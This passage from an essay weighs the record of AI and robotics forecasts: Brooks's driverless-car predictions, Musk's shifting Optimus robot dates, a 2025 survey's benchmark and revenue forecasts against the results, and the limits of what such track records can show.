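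He also has to decide which services count as driverless. Waymo's taxis look like the service he said would take longer, but people still help them remotely, so he doesn't count them as the technology that companies promised. That reading of his 2018 prediction is defensible, but a less sympathetic grader might mark him down. For his prediction about driverless taxis in 50 cities, he relaxed the definition to include Waymo, and the prediction was still correct.

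One of his open predictions, which bears directly on self-sufficient AI, is that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

### Tesla's promises

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given many dates for the company's Optimus robot. Morris (2024) reports the first two in the table, and Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) reports the third. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports the latest.

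| Date of promise | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | He postponed both three months later |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | No material use in factories by January 2026, and no deliveries to other companies expected before late 2027 |
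| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things | No evidence of even hundreds |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

In April 2024, outside customers were supposed to get their robots by about the end of 2025. By October 2026, the expected delivery date had moved to about the end of 2027.

Musk became more cautious during 2026. In January he said production would follow an S-curve and that the early rate would be "agonizingly slow", according to Fortune (2026). He later refused to give a production target for the year. Electrek (2026) quotes his explanation that a new production line moves only as fast as the slowest of the robot's 10,000 parts.

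Tesla started making Optimus on its high-volume line in California in October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for making 20,000 robots a week, though Lambert reports that Musk said reaching that rate would take at least a year. That rate would amount to about a million robots a year, five times what Denain and Rivière suppose for the whole world at that date.

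Musk listed the same problems that Brooks and Lee emphasise. He called the hand the main difficulty, because fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and robot skin doesn't heal. Tesla also has to keep the robot from wearing out after a month and improve its AI. The company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect data.

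One company is a small sample, and Musk gives bolder dates than most executives. But Brooks mentions the head of another humanoid robot company who promised robots in 10% of American homes by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Such promises help attract investors and staff, so they may not match what the executives expect.

### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on deployment?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Much of the record fits this pattern. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI at mathematics and overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual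 figure was 0.01 million.

A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 is a harder test of Patel's idea. Most respondents were followers of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
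| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

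These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where AI 2027 was also too high. People who already expected rapid progress had no strong tendency to underestimate it, so the underestimates in the 2022 tournament may have had more to do with who was forecasting, and with forecasting before ChatGPT, than with benchmarks.

Revenue contradicts the second half of Patel's claim. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. From that base, even respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Revenue isn't the same as usefulness, but customers were clearly paying for AI products, and sooner than AI enthusiasts had expected.

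Hardware is perhaps a better dividing line than deployment, but it still isn't much of a guide to robots. AI models can spread without new factories, while robots and carbon capture can't. But SpaceX launched far more Falcon 9 rockets than Brooks had foreseen, and energy specialists long underestimated solar power.

### What can the record establish?

The record of AI forecasts so far contains far fewer independent tests than questions. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Improvements in language models drove all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated those models would have missed them all. Treated as a single surprise, the results were only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65,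 but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes were independent.

The choice of questions also matters. Researchers design benchmarks that current models mostly fail, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Companies then work hard to raise their models' scores on the best-known ones. Forecasts about benchmarks therefore tend to cover work where AI has room to improve and companies are paying to improve it.

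Forecasting well over one year is also weak evidence of being right over thirty. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. Cotra came third out of 421, which is impressive, but none of the questions she was scored on involved mines or robots. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions whose answers are now known and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

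Anthropic has made a bolder forecast, predicting "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at around 6%, using a more precise definition. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

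No forecast of machines that build and repair one another without people has reached its target date. For now, the closest tests are of individual steps toward this, such as whether Tesla delivers robots to customers by the end of 2027 and how long the robots' hands last.
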